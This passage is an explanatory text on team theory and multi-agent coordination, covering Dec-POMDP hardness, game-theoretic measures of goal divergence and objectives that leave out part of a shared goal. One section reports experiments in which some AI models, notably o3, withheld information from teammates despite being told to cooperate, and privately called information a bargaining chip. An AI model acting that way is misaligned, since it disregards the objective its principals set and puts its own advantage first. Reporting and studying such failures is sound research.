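which is largest at p = 0.8, where it is 6.4. This is a Nash equilibrium too, because if one driver takes A with probability 0.8, the other expects 6.4 from either road. So the drivers do slightly better than if both simply took the Autobahn, and they lose 1.6 compared with a split, for no other reason than that nothing distinguishes them.

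They could recover the loss by using any visible difference between them, provided they both think of the same rule. If both can see the number plates, for example, the car with the lower number could take the Autobahn, but the opposite rule would work just as well. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate without speaking by settling on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 language models with one another and with people on tasks of this sort. It raises the concern that what stands out to a model may not stand out to a person, so the two could fail to coordinate when they can exchange only a few words, as in a search and rescue operation.

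### Acting on different information

In the flood example, the best plan gives road B to driver 1, who has the radio. A phone adds nothing to that plan. If driver 2 takes B instead, driver 1 can phone on flooded mornings, which raises the daily average from 6.5 to 7.5. The value of communication to a team therefore depends on which member acts on the information.

Groves and Radner studied this problem in an economy where several enterprises need a scarce resource, such as steel. Each enterprise manager knows the conditions in their own plant, and a resource manager knows how much steel there is. All the managers want to maximize expected total output. Groves and Radner compared four arrangements. In the first, the managers tell one another nothing. In the second, the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise manager replies with the quantity they would demand. In the third,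 the enterprise managers tell the resource manager everything they know and learn the supply in return. In the fourth, every manager knows everything.

The single exchange of prices and demands did as well as full reports to the resource manager. It did worse than complete communication, but the loss, as a percentage of the value of communication, approaches zero as the number of enterprises grows. These results assume a quadratic production function and independent uncertainties. They also depend on the managers being a team, because the decisions that are best for total output do not maximise each enterprise's profit at any common price. A manager who cared about the enterprise's own profit would want to make different decisions.

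The missing information can even be about the payoff itself, as in assistance games, where a machine shares a person's payoff but has to learn what it is.

### Computing the plan

Even an engineer who controls every agent's program may be unable to find the best programs. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) introduced the standard model of this problem, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It describes situations such as two robots pushing a box while each sees only through its own sensors.

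A Dec-POMDP has a set of states, including a starting state, and m agents, each with its own actions and possible observations. When the agents take actions a¹, …, aᵐ in state s, the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ), and the team receives one reward, R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ). Agent *i* then sees its own observation oⁱ, and the probability of each combination of observations is O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′). An agent's policy gives an action for every sequence of observations it could have made. The aim is to choose the agents' policies to maximize the expected sum of rewards over T steps. With one agent this is a POMDP, and if that agent also sees the state exactly, it is a Markov decision process (MDP).

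The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose that each of two agents receives one of two observations at every step and then chooses one of two actions. Over three steps, an agent can face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of observations, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies for each agent and about 268 million pairs of policies. Over five steps, there are 62 sequences and about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs.

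A problem with many candidate solutions isn't necessarily hard, since clever methods can often avoid checking them all. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is hard in general, whatever method is used. They asked whether some joint policy earns an expected reward of at least K, with T smaller than the number of states, and showed that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer could write down and check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

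It follows that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. This result doesn't depend on open questions such as whether P equals NP. Although it hasn't been proved, any exact algorithm probably also needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with the problem's size. By comparison, polynomial-time algorithms solve MDPs, and exact algorithms for POMDPs take exponential time at worst.

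The proof turns a floor-tiling problem into a problem for two agents. The floor is n squares by n squares, there are several types of tile, and rules fix the corner tile and which types may lie side by side. The description gives n in binary, so it can be very short even for an enormous floor, since 20 binary digits are enough for a trillion squares. A random process shows each agent one square, and each agent names a tile for its square without knowing which square the other saw. If both saw the same square, they must name the same tile. The team gets 0 if the two answers meet these requirements and −1 if they don't.

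An agent that could see both squares would only have to name two tiles that fit each other. But an agent that sees one square must give an answer that fits whatever the other agent says about any neighbouring square. The team can be sure of getting 0 only if both agents' policies encode the same correct tiling of the whole floor, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is known to be NEXP-complete. Neither agent is trying to deceive the other, and all the hardness comes from what each one can't see.

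The theorem covers exact solutions in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximations or easy special cases. If the agents can share all their observations instantly and at no cost, they can act as a single agent and face only a POMDP. According to Garrido-Merchán, any Dec-POMDP can also be rewritten exactly as a single-agent problem whose states are probability distributions over the situations the agents might be in. This requires a full model of the world, and the theorem implies that rewriting and solving the problem this way is still hard in general. Agents can instead learn by trial and error, but a single score for the whole team gives each of them little information about its own contribution.

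### Telling AI agents to share an objective

Team theorists assume that team members share a payoff. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) found that the vast majority of research on building AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners also gives all teammates one reward function. People who use language models as agents usually can't set a payoff, so they write an instruction and hope that the model adopts the objective it describes.

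In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in a setting where cooperating should have been easy. Ten agents, all running the same model, worked for twenty rounds in a simulated company. Each agent always had two open tasks, and each task needed four specific pieces of information out of a hundred. Each piece started with only one agent, and a public directory showed who held what. Agents could send any number of messages and kept a copy of any piece they sent. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and to maximise "the system's overall revenue".

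A completed task added $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submitted it, and sending information changed nothing for the sender. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would therefore have been indifferent to requests for help, while an agent with the stated objective would have granted them all. Under the best policy, which needs no calculation, each agent asks for every missing piece, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task once it is complete. Asking takes one round and submitting happens in the next, so ten agents with two tasks at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in twenty rounds. Agents that Yadav and colleagues programmed to follow this policy completed 204 on average, slightly more because information spread through the group over time.

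The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent all the requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of 204.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
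|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 could evidently do the work, since it reached 94.9 per cent when the system handled sharing for it. It stayed at 15.2 per cent when the system handled only its requests. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, did well only when the system handled its requests.

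Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly failed to cooperate. The evidence is good for o3, although its 15.2 per cent also reflects a failure to submit tasks. In that condition, it submitted only 42.6 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces. Had it submitted every one, it would have completed about 73 tasks, or 36 per cent of the ceiling, so most of the shortfall would have remained. The agents' private notes also support the conclusion about o3. The researchers searched them for words about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found such words in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes and in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Such notes may rationalise a choice rather than explain it, but nothing in the task required bargaining.

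The conclusion is much less secure for o3-mini. When it made its own requests, it answered 94.6 per cent of those it received and completed half the possible tasks, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Its answer rate fell to 17.2 per cent only when the system made its requests automatically. That change shouldn't make an agent less willing to help, so something else about the condition, perhaps the large number of automatic messages, seems to have confused it.

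In a further test, the researchers paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. An agent that was already maximising the group's revenue would have had no reason to change, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly did. But o3 went from 34 tasks to 100, which suggests that it had been taking its own revenue into account. The bonus was somewhat larger than it sounds, since a task needs four pieces and could earn its helpers up to $4,000. It may also have worked partly by hinting that sharing was expected. Stating the best policy in the prompt, without a bonus, raised o3's output by 83 per cent and doubled GPT-5-mini's, so some of the failure came from how the models interpreted "cooperate".

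All eight models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between a model's general capability and its score, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one. They also ran each condition only five times and never mixed different models in one group. The experiment still shows that an instruction to share an objective can fail even when a model loses nothing by following it, and that the failure varies widely between models given the same instruction.

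### Groups of similar agents

Newer models still have trouble even when they are willing to help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other Claude models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents could talk freely, but each had to notice that what it alone knew was important, and the others had to let that information outweigh an apparent consensus.

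Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together over twelve hours. The agents wrote code on separate machines and submitted changes to be merged into a common version. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were merged, because the proposals conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high success rate with real work on the same files. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad. The share of changes merged therefore measures how well the agents avoided conflicts, and is little evidence of whether they achieved what they were asked to do.

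In an early version of this experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the text they are given, so when these are alike, they tend to do the same thing even if they have countless options.

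Whether this is useful depends on the task. If two of those agents had needed to pick the same name without speaking, a randomly chosen pair would have succeeded at least 18/30 × 17/29, or 35 per cent, of the time, a high rate given that almost any string of letters would do. But the agents needed different names, just as the two drivers need different roads. Two identical drivers who always follow their first thought will end up on the same road. Their similarity helps if they can see a difference between themselves, such as their number plates, because they will probably think of the same rule for using it.

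Agents that can communicate may also create the differences they need. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to search 15 software projects for security flaws, and a forum to discuss their work. The agents built tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Running Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. The group used about four times as much computation, measured in text generated, and about half of its finds lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods used a similar amount of computation per flaw. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so at least in this case the group mostly found flaws that the separate agents had missed.

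## Measuring how far the objectives of several agents diverge

Few groups of agents share exactly the same utility function, so it is often more useful to ask how far apart their objectives are. The two drivers disagree about who should have the Autobahn, but they are closer to being a team than two Go players are, because both drivers lose if they meet on the beachfront. Researchers have tried to quantify this divergence in several ways. Their methods give different results for the two-road game, mainly because some measure what the agents want and others measure how much would have to change before the agents cooperated.

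### Why one number is hard to define

The simplest candidate measure is the correlation between the players' payoffs over all the outcomes of a game. It is 1 in a common-payoff game and −1 in a constant-sum game, and it doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of either player's utility function. In the two-road game it is 0.15, so the drivers have a weak tendency to do well together.

But the correlation gives every outcome the same weight, including outcomes that no player would bring about. Suppose we add a muddy track. A driver who takes it gets −10 whatever the other does, and leaves the other driver's road clear. Neither driver would take it, and both still end up on the Autobahn with 3 each. Yet the correlation falls from 0.15 to −0.11, so the drivers now count as mild opponents. We could weight each outcome by its probability, but then we would have to know how the agents will play,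 which we often want the measure to help us predict. Sourbut and colleagues add that such weights would hide disagreements about outcomes that don't occur.

The correlation is also the same in both directions, even though one agent can serve another's interests without the other reciprocating. One proposal in *how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, avoids this by scoring each player's choice separately. To score player B's choice, it holds player A's choice fixed and rates A's payoff from 0 (the worst B could have done to A) to 1 (the best). If driver 1 takes the Autobahn, driver 1 gets 3 if driver 2 takes it too and 6 if driver 2 takes the beachfront, so driver 2 scores 0 for the Autobahn and 1 for the beachfront.

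The person who asked the question accepted this answer, but it measures how a player's action affects another player without considering the reason for the action. Driver 2 takes the Autobahn because it is the better road, and would get the same score of 0 for taking it out of spite. B's own payoffs don't enter the formula, so someone who deliberately loses at Go scores 1, even though Go is a constant-sum game. One could reply that a player who tries to lose must want to lose, in which case the payoffs we wrote down were not that player's utilities.

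A game in which every outcome gives both players 1 can't be placed on any scale from "opposed" to "identical". It is a common-payoff game, because the players always get the same payoff, and a constant-sum game, because their payoffs always add up to 2. The correlation between their payoffs is undefined, since it is zero divided by zero. Nearby games don't settle where it belongs. If we change the payoffs so that both players slightly prefer the same outcome, the correlation is 1, and if we change them so that one player's gain is the other's loss, it is −1, however small the change.

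The constant game is trivial, but it shows that two agents who hardly care what happens can count as complete opponents. To treat a mild disagreement as less serious than a bitter one, we have to measure on a common scale how strongly each agent feels, and preferences alone don't supply that scale.

### The common part and the competing part

Another approach separates what two players have in common from what they compete over. If their payoffs are u₁ and u₂, the common part of the game is (u₁ + u₂)/2, which both players receive. The competing part is (u₁ − u₂)/2, which player 1 receives and player 2 loses. Adding the two parts recovers u₁, and subtracting the competing part from the common part recovers u₂. The two-road game splits as follows.

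| Roads taken by drivers 1 and 2 | Common part | Competing part |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 2 |
| B and A | 4 | −2 |
| B and B | 0 | 0 |

The common part is highest, at 4, when the drivers take different roads. The competing part is a zero-sum game in which each driver does best to take the Autobahn. Its value, the most driver 1 can guarantee whatever driver 2 does, is 0.

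In 2013 Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai combined these two figures into the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Player 1 gets the peak of the common part plus the value of the competing part, and player 2 gets the peak minus that value. For the drivers this comes to 4 each. They would reach it by taking different roads, with the one on the Autobahn paying the other 2. The coco value is therefore a prediction, or a recommendation, for players who can make binding agreements and pay one another.

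*An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games* (Demuynck, Seel and Tran, 2022) uses the same kind of split to measure how hard it is to cooperate without such payments. It first subtracts each player's average payoff, because a bonus that a player gets in every outcome doesn't affect the conflict. The index is then the sum of the squared payoffs in the competing part divided by the same sum for the whole game. It is 0 for a common-payoff game and 1 for a zero-sum game. In the two-road game, it is 16/37.5, or about 0.43.

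Demuynck and colleagues compare three games that have the same coco value, 95 for player 1 and 145 for player 2, but very different indices. In one, player 2 always gets exactly 50 more than player 1, so the players rank the outcomes alike and the index is 0. In another, the sum of the payoffs varies only between 160 and 240, while the gap between them ranges from 500 in player 1's favour to 600 in player 2's, and the index is 0.997. The third game, about two hot dog vendors, has an index of 0.514. All three pairs of players could settle on the same division if they had binding agreements and side payments, but without these, only the players who rank the outcomes alike can expect to reach the best total easily.

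There is some evidence that the index tracks behaviour. In one experiment that Demuynck and colleagues discuss, pairs of people divided their resources between producing something and fighting over it. The index is higher when a small advantage in fighting wins a larger share, and participants in that condition fought more and earned less.

The index still has the correlation's main fault. When both players' payoffs vary by the same amount, as the drivers' do, it equals (1 − correlation)/2, so adding the muddy track raises it from 0.43 to 0.55. It also depends on the players' units. If two players have identical payoffs, multiplying one player's payoffs by ten raises the index from 0 to 0.40, even though their preferences are still the same. The index is reliable only when the payoffs are already on a common scale, as sums of money might be.

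Nobody could write out the payoffs for a large population, so *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that two agents drawn at random have incompatible goals in a given area. If seven of ten residents want a street closed to cars and three want it open, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, for a score of 0.47. The same residents could agree completely about schools, and a single score for the whole group would not show this difference. If a population is split evenly among k incompatible goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k as the population grows.

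Kierans and colleagues define two agents with the same goal as having no conflict, so self-regarding goals have to be worded carefully when using this measure. If we record both drivers' goal as "have the Autobahn to myself", they score 0, even though they can't both get what they want. Each goal therefore has to name the driver who gets the road.

### Acting as if they shared a function

Agents can have different utility functions and still behave as if they had one in common. A potential game is a game for which such a function exists. In the definition that Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, use, a function φ of the players' joint choices is a potential if, whenever one player alone changes its choice, φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

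φ(new choice, others' choices) − φ(old choice, others' choices) = the change in that player's own payoff.

We can build the potential φ of the two-road game one move at a time. We set φ = 0 when both drivers are on the beachfront. If one driver moves to the Autobahn, that driver's payoff rises from 0 to 6, so φ = 6 when the drivers are split. If the other driver follows, the second driver's payoff rises from 2 to 3, so φ rises by 1 to 7 when both are on the Autobahn. These values are the same whichever driver moves first, so φ is a well-defined function of the outcome.

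Some games have no potential. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The losing player can win by turning over their own coin, so the players can cycle through all four outcomes, with the player who moves gaining at each step. A potential would have to rise at every step, so it would be higher when the players returned to the first outcome than when they started there, but it can have only one value for each outcome.

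The drivers thus act as if they both wanted to maximise φ, which peaks at 7 when both take the Autobahn. Total welfare peaks at 8 when they take different routes. An observer who saw each driver always make the choice that raised φ might mistake them for a team with shared interests.

The difference comes from a term in the payoffs that φ leaves out. Driver 1's payoff is φ, minus 4 if driver 2 takes the Autobahn. If both take the Autobahn, for example, driver 1 gets 7 − 4 = 3. The deduction depends only on what driver 2 does, so it doesn't affect driver 1's choice. Candogan and colleagues call a component like this "nonstrategic". They show that any finite game is the sum of a nonstrategic component, a potential component that works like a common interest, and a "harmonic" component that contains cycles like the one in matching pennies. The two-road game has no harmonic component.

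The nonstrategic component does not affect which outcomes are equilibria, but it has a large effect on how good those equilibria are. If we removed the deduction of 4 from both drivers' payoffs, each would receive φ, giving them a common-payoff game with a correlation of 1. The traffic jam would then be the best outcome for both. Every comparison a driver makes between its own two roads would stay the same, so no record of which roads the drivers take, however long, could distinguish a perfect team from two drivers who are getting in each other's way. To measure how far their objectives diverge, we need to know how each driver values what the other does.

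### How much concern for the other driver is enough

Instead of describing the drivers' present objectives, we can ask how much those objectives would have to change before a split became stable. Suppose each driver maximises its own payoff plus a share λ of the other's. If the other driver is on the Autobahn, joining it is worth 3 + 3λ, and taking the beachfront is worth 2 + 6λ. The beachfront is better when

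2 + 6λ > 3 + 3λ, which means λ > 1/3.

The driver who has the Autobahn alone gets 6 + 2λ and would get 0 by moving, so it stays for any positive λ. A split is therefore stable when λ is above 1/3. Below 1/3, both drivers take the Autobahn, as they do when λ is 0.

At λ = 0.3, the Autobahn is worth 3.9 and the beachfront 3.8, and the total is still 6. At λ = 0.35, they are worth 4.05 and 4.1, and the total can rise to 8. Raising the drivers' concern for each other from 0 to 0.3 therefore doesn't change the total, but a further 0.05 can. Drivers who dislike each other, with a negative λ, also both take the Autobahn. From the outcome alone, we couldn't distinguish them from drivers who care about each other a fair amount, but too little to change their choice.

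The jump depends on the drivers being able to settle who goes where. If nothing distinguishes them, each takes the Autobahn in equilibrium with probability (6 + 2λ)/(5 + 5λ) once λ exceeds 1/3. This probability falls gradually from 1 at λ = 1/3 to 0.93 at λ = 1/2 and 0.8 at λ = 1, the same as for two identical drivers who care only about the total. The expected total at these three values rises from 6 to 6.2 to 6.4. So whether a small change of values has an abrupt or a gradual effect can depend on an incidental detail, such as whether the drivers can read each other's number plates.

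*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) extends this threshold to games in general. It defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest α for which adding α times total welfare to every player's payoff makes an outcome with the highest total welfare a Nash equilibrium. To calculate the level, Apt and Schäfer take each way a player could profit by leaving the best outcome and divide the player's gain by the fall in total welfare. A driver who leaves the beachfront for the Autobahn gains 1 and lowers the total by 2, so the level is 1/2. This matches the earlier threshold, because adding half of the total gives a driver 1.5 times its own payoff plus 0.5 times the other's, a ratio of 3 to 1.

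One can also express the threshold as a transfer of reward. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines it as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, passing the rest to the others, while still having an incentive to cooperate. The two drivers could each keep up to 3/4. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to games that unfold over many steps. This share always lies between 1/n, where all n agents receive the same team reward, and 1, where they need to transfer nothing.

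Other games have thresholds too. In one type that Apt and Schäfer analyse, each player picks one of the facilities available to it, and everyone who picks the same facility splits its cost. The selfishness level is 0 as long as the most expensive facility costs no more than twice the cheapest, and above that it rises with the ratio between them. In a public goods game, n players put money into a pot, a banker multiplies it by c, and the players share the result equally. The selfishness level is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1) when c is below n. With c = 2, it is about 0.33 for three players and 0.8 for ten, so players in larger groups need more concern for one another.

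The level is infinite for some games, such as one in which rival firms choose how much to produce. Suppose the firms have agreed on the output that maximises their joint profit, and one firm produces slightly more. Its own profit rises roughly in proportion to the extra output. Joint profit falls only in proportion to the square of the extra output, because the curve is flat at its peak. The smaller the extra output, the larger the firm's gain relative to the group's loss, and this ratio has no upper limit. Any firm that gives its own profit even slightly more weight than the others' will therefore deviate from the agreement. The deviation may be very small, so an infinite level doesn't imply a serious loss. The price of anarchy does measure the size of the loss, by comparing the best total payoff with the total in the worst equilibrium.

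The selfishness level also requires the drivers' payoffs to be on a common scale. If we multiply driver 2's payoffs by ten, the total is highest when driver 1 takes the beachfront. Driver 1 would gain 1 by returning to the Autobahn, but this would lower the total from 62 to 33, so the selfishness level drops from 1/2 to 1/29.

### When the agents act for other people

Sourbut and colleagues designed their measures for delegation games, in which each agent acts for a principal whose preferences may differ from its own. In their example, the drivers act for passengers, whose payoffs are as follows, with passenger 1's first.

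| | Driver 2 takes A | Driver 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Driver 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Passenger 1 wants to take the scenic beachfront road and wants the other car to stay off it. If driver 1 took that road and driver 2 took the Autobahn, the passengers' payoffs would total 10. But the drivers follow their own payoffs and both take the Autobahn, so the passengers' payoffs total 5.

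Sourbut and colleagues distinguish two factors in how well an agent serves its principal. *Individual alignment* is whether the two have the same preferences, and *individual capability* is how well the agent pursues its own preferences. They make the same distinction for the group, between *collective alignment* and *collective capability*.

To compare two utility functions, they first remove the arbitrary zero and unit by subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of size. In the worked example, the central value is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs, and the size is the largest distance from it. Both functions then run from −1 to 1. Individual alignment is

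IA = 1 − ½ × (the distance between the agent's function and the principal's),

where the distance is the largest gap at any outcome. For driver 1 and passenger 1 the gap is largest, at 4/3, when driver 1 takes the beachfront and driver 2 the Autobahn. This is passenger 1's favourite outcome and one of driver 1's poorer ones. Driver 1's alignment is therefore 1/3, and driver 2's is 5/6.

Collective alignment measures how close agents are to an imaginary agent that wants only the group's welfare. It is 1 minus their average distance from that agent, with more weight for agents whose payoffs vary more. The two drivers score 1/3. They score 0.35 if we use the average payoff as the centre and straight-line distance, as Sourbut and colleagues do in their simulations. Unlike the competitiveness index, this measure gives agents with identical preferences a score of 1 whatever units their payoffs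 are in. But it depends on how much weight each outcome gets, and the muddy track would lower the 0.35 to 0.26.

An agent's individual capability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, where its payoff falls between those of its worst and best possible responses to the others. If driver 2 is on the beachfront, driver 1 can get anything from 0 to 6, so its capability is 0.75 if it averages 4.5. Collective capability measures how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the best total they could reach. For two drivers who make no individual mistakes, a collective capability of 0 guarantees a total of only 6, as in the traffic jam, while 0.5 guarantees 7 and 1 guarantees 8. The measure is the same whether they coordinate by talking, making commitments or following a convention.

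Sourbut and colleagues then prove a limit on how much the principals can lose, compared with the best average payoff they could have had:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first sum accounts for agents wanting something different from their principals, and gives more weight to principals whose payoffs vary more. Here m̂ᵢ is the size of a principal's payoffs, n is the number of principals, and K depends on the choice of distance. In the square brackets, w* is the agents' best possible average payoff, w₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the average in the worst equilibrium allowing for their individual mistakes. The bracketed terms are therefore what the agents lose through those mistakes and through a collective capability, CC, below 1. The factor r* converts the agents' units into the principals'.

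The remainder R arises because the agents may trade off one party against another at a different rate from the one best for the principals. R can be made zero if the rates match or if all the agents have the same preferences. Otherwise, even agents who are perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with their own principals guarantee the principals only a Pareto-optimal outcome, which may not have the highest total.

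In the example, the formula's bound holds but rules out no outcome. When both drivers take the Autobahn, the passengers average 2.5 instead of 5, a loss of 2.5. The bound on this loss is about 3.7, but the largest possible loss is 3.5, which occurs when both drivers take the beachfront.

A separate bound for collective alignment does better. Each driver would get 6 from its favourite outcome, but they can't both have their favourite, and the best average they can reach is 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this gap is at most (K Σ mᵢ/n)(1 − CA), where mᵢ is the size of agent i's payoffs and CA is collective alignment. For the drivers, the bound is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gap. Low collective alignment therefore allows a large conflict over who gets their way, which agents could not remove by cooperating more skilfully.

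Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random delegation games. They held three of the measures at 0.9, varied the fourth from 0 to 1, and generated 25 games at each step, each with about ten outcomes. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The same general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. We shouldn't read too much into the results for capability, because the researchers used the definitions of capability to decide which outcomes the simulated agents could reach. The payoffs in real tasks may also look nothing like randomly drawn ones.

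In practice, an observer would have to estimate these measures from limited observations. Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An observer who knows the payoffs in a sample of outcomes can compare them directly, but agents who always cooperate badly may never reveal how well they could have done. For an AI system, however, we usually see only its behaviour, not its payoffs, and the potential of the two-road game showed that behaviour can leave the most important part of the payoffs undetermined.

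### Nearly identical preferences and a very bad outcome

Sourbut and colleagues use a game called the Traveller's Dilemma to prove that a collective alignment close to 1 is not good enough. Two travellers have lost identical suitcases, and the airline asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. It pays both the lower claim, but adds $2 for the traveller who made it and deducts $2 from the other. If the claims are equal, both get what they claimed.

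The two travellers' interests are almost the same. Both want the lower claim to be high, and their payoffs never differ by more than 4, while each payoff can range from 0 to 101. With the distance from the worked example, their collective alignment is 0.96.

But if both claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The other then does better to claim 98, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2, which pays them 4 in total instead of 200, and no pair of claims pays less. If we raise the highest permitted claim and leave the bonus at 2, collective alignment and the share of the possible payoff that the travellers lose both approach 1. They lose it because each is capable of pursuing its own interests but they lack collective capability, such as a way of committing themselves to claim 100.

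Apt and Schäfer cite many experiments in which people tend to cooperate in the Traveller's Dilemma and similar games, although standard theory rules this out. The game also looks less alarming by their measure, the selfishness level. A traveller who lowers their claim from 100 to 99 gains 1 and reduces the combined payoff by 2, so the selfishness level is 1/2, the same as in the two-road game.

Although the drivers have a collective alignment of 1/3 and the travellers 0.96, both pairs therefore need the same amount of concern for each other. In both games, the best outcome becomes stable once each player gives the other's payoff a third of the weight it gives its own. For the travellers, both claiming 2 also remains an equilibrium. A traveller who expects the other to claim 2 would lose 2 by claiming more, and the other would gain 2, which isn't worthwhile when the other's money counts for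 a third as much.

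## Objectives that leave out part of the shared utility

An agent can do harm even when everyone agrees on the goal, because the explicit objective it receives may cover only part of that goal. For example, a hospital's staff and patients may all want treatment to be quick and good, while the scheduling software counts only waiting times.

### Dividing ten units between two goods

Suppose a town has 10 units of money for schools and parks. Everyone agrees that the result is worth √x + √y, where x is the amount spent on schools and y the amount spent on parks, so each further unit spent on either one adds less than the one before. The best division is 5 units each, which is worth 2√5, or about 4.47. An agent that counts only schools spends all 10 units on them, which is worth about 3.16.

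Such an agent can be useful at first. If schools start with 1 unit and parks with 9, the shared utility is 4.00. As the agent moves money to schools, the shared utility rises to 4.47 at the even split, then falls to 3.16 when schools have all 10 units. The agent's own score, √x, rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score wouldn't know when to stop the agent.

Now suppose one agent counts only schools and another counts only parks. If each controls 5 units, the town gets 4.47 again, although neither agent has the town's objective. If the schools agent controls 9 units and the parks agent 1, the town gets 4.00, so making one agent better at winning funds can make the town worse off.

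The agents' power must reflect the importance of the goods they count, so it need not be equal. Suppose schools matter twice as much as the other good, so that spending x on schools and y on the other good is worth 2√x + √y. The best division of the 10 units is then 8 for schools and 2 for the other good, which is worth 7.07, while an even split is worth 6.71. Whoever sets the shares needs to know how much each good matters, because the agents' objectives leave this out. The agents must also be unable to take each other's money, since each would want all 10 units.

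Even with equal power, the self-regarding drivers in the two-road game reach a total welfare of 6 instead of 8. Each driver counts only its own half of total welfare, much as each of the town's agents counts one good. But a driver's choice of road changes the other driver's payoff, whereas the schools agent's spending on schools doesn't affect the parks budget.

An objective can also include both goods and still fail. An agent that maximises 1.1x + y gets more from every unit it spends on schools, so it spends nothing on parks, just as it would if the objective left them out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some trade-offs between the two, it sacrifices satisfaction completely. Wrong weights do less damage if the objective keeps the diminishing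 returns. In the original town, where the goods matter equally, an agent that maximises 2√x + √y spends 8 units on schools and 2 on parks, which is worth 4.24 to the town.

### When the loss has no limit

The town can lose at most 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31 by neglecting parks if the result is worth √x + √y. If the result is worth ln x + ln y instead, the loss has no limit.

| Schools | Parks | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
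|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |

Each further tenfold cut in the parks budget now lowers the town's utility by about 2.3, while the gain to schools shrinks towards zero. An agent that counts only the benefit to schools will still make these cuts.

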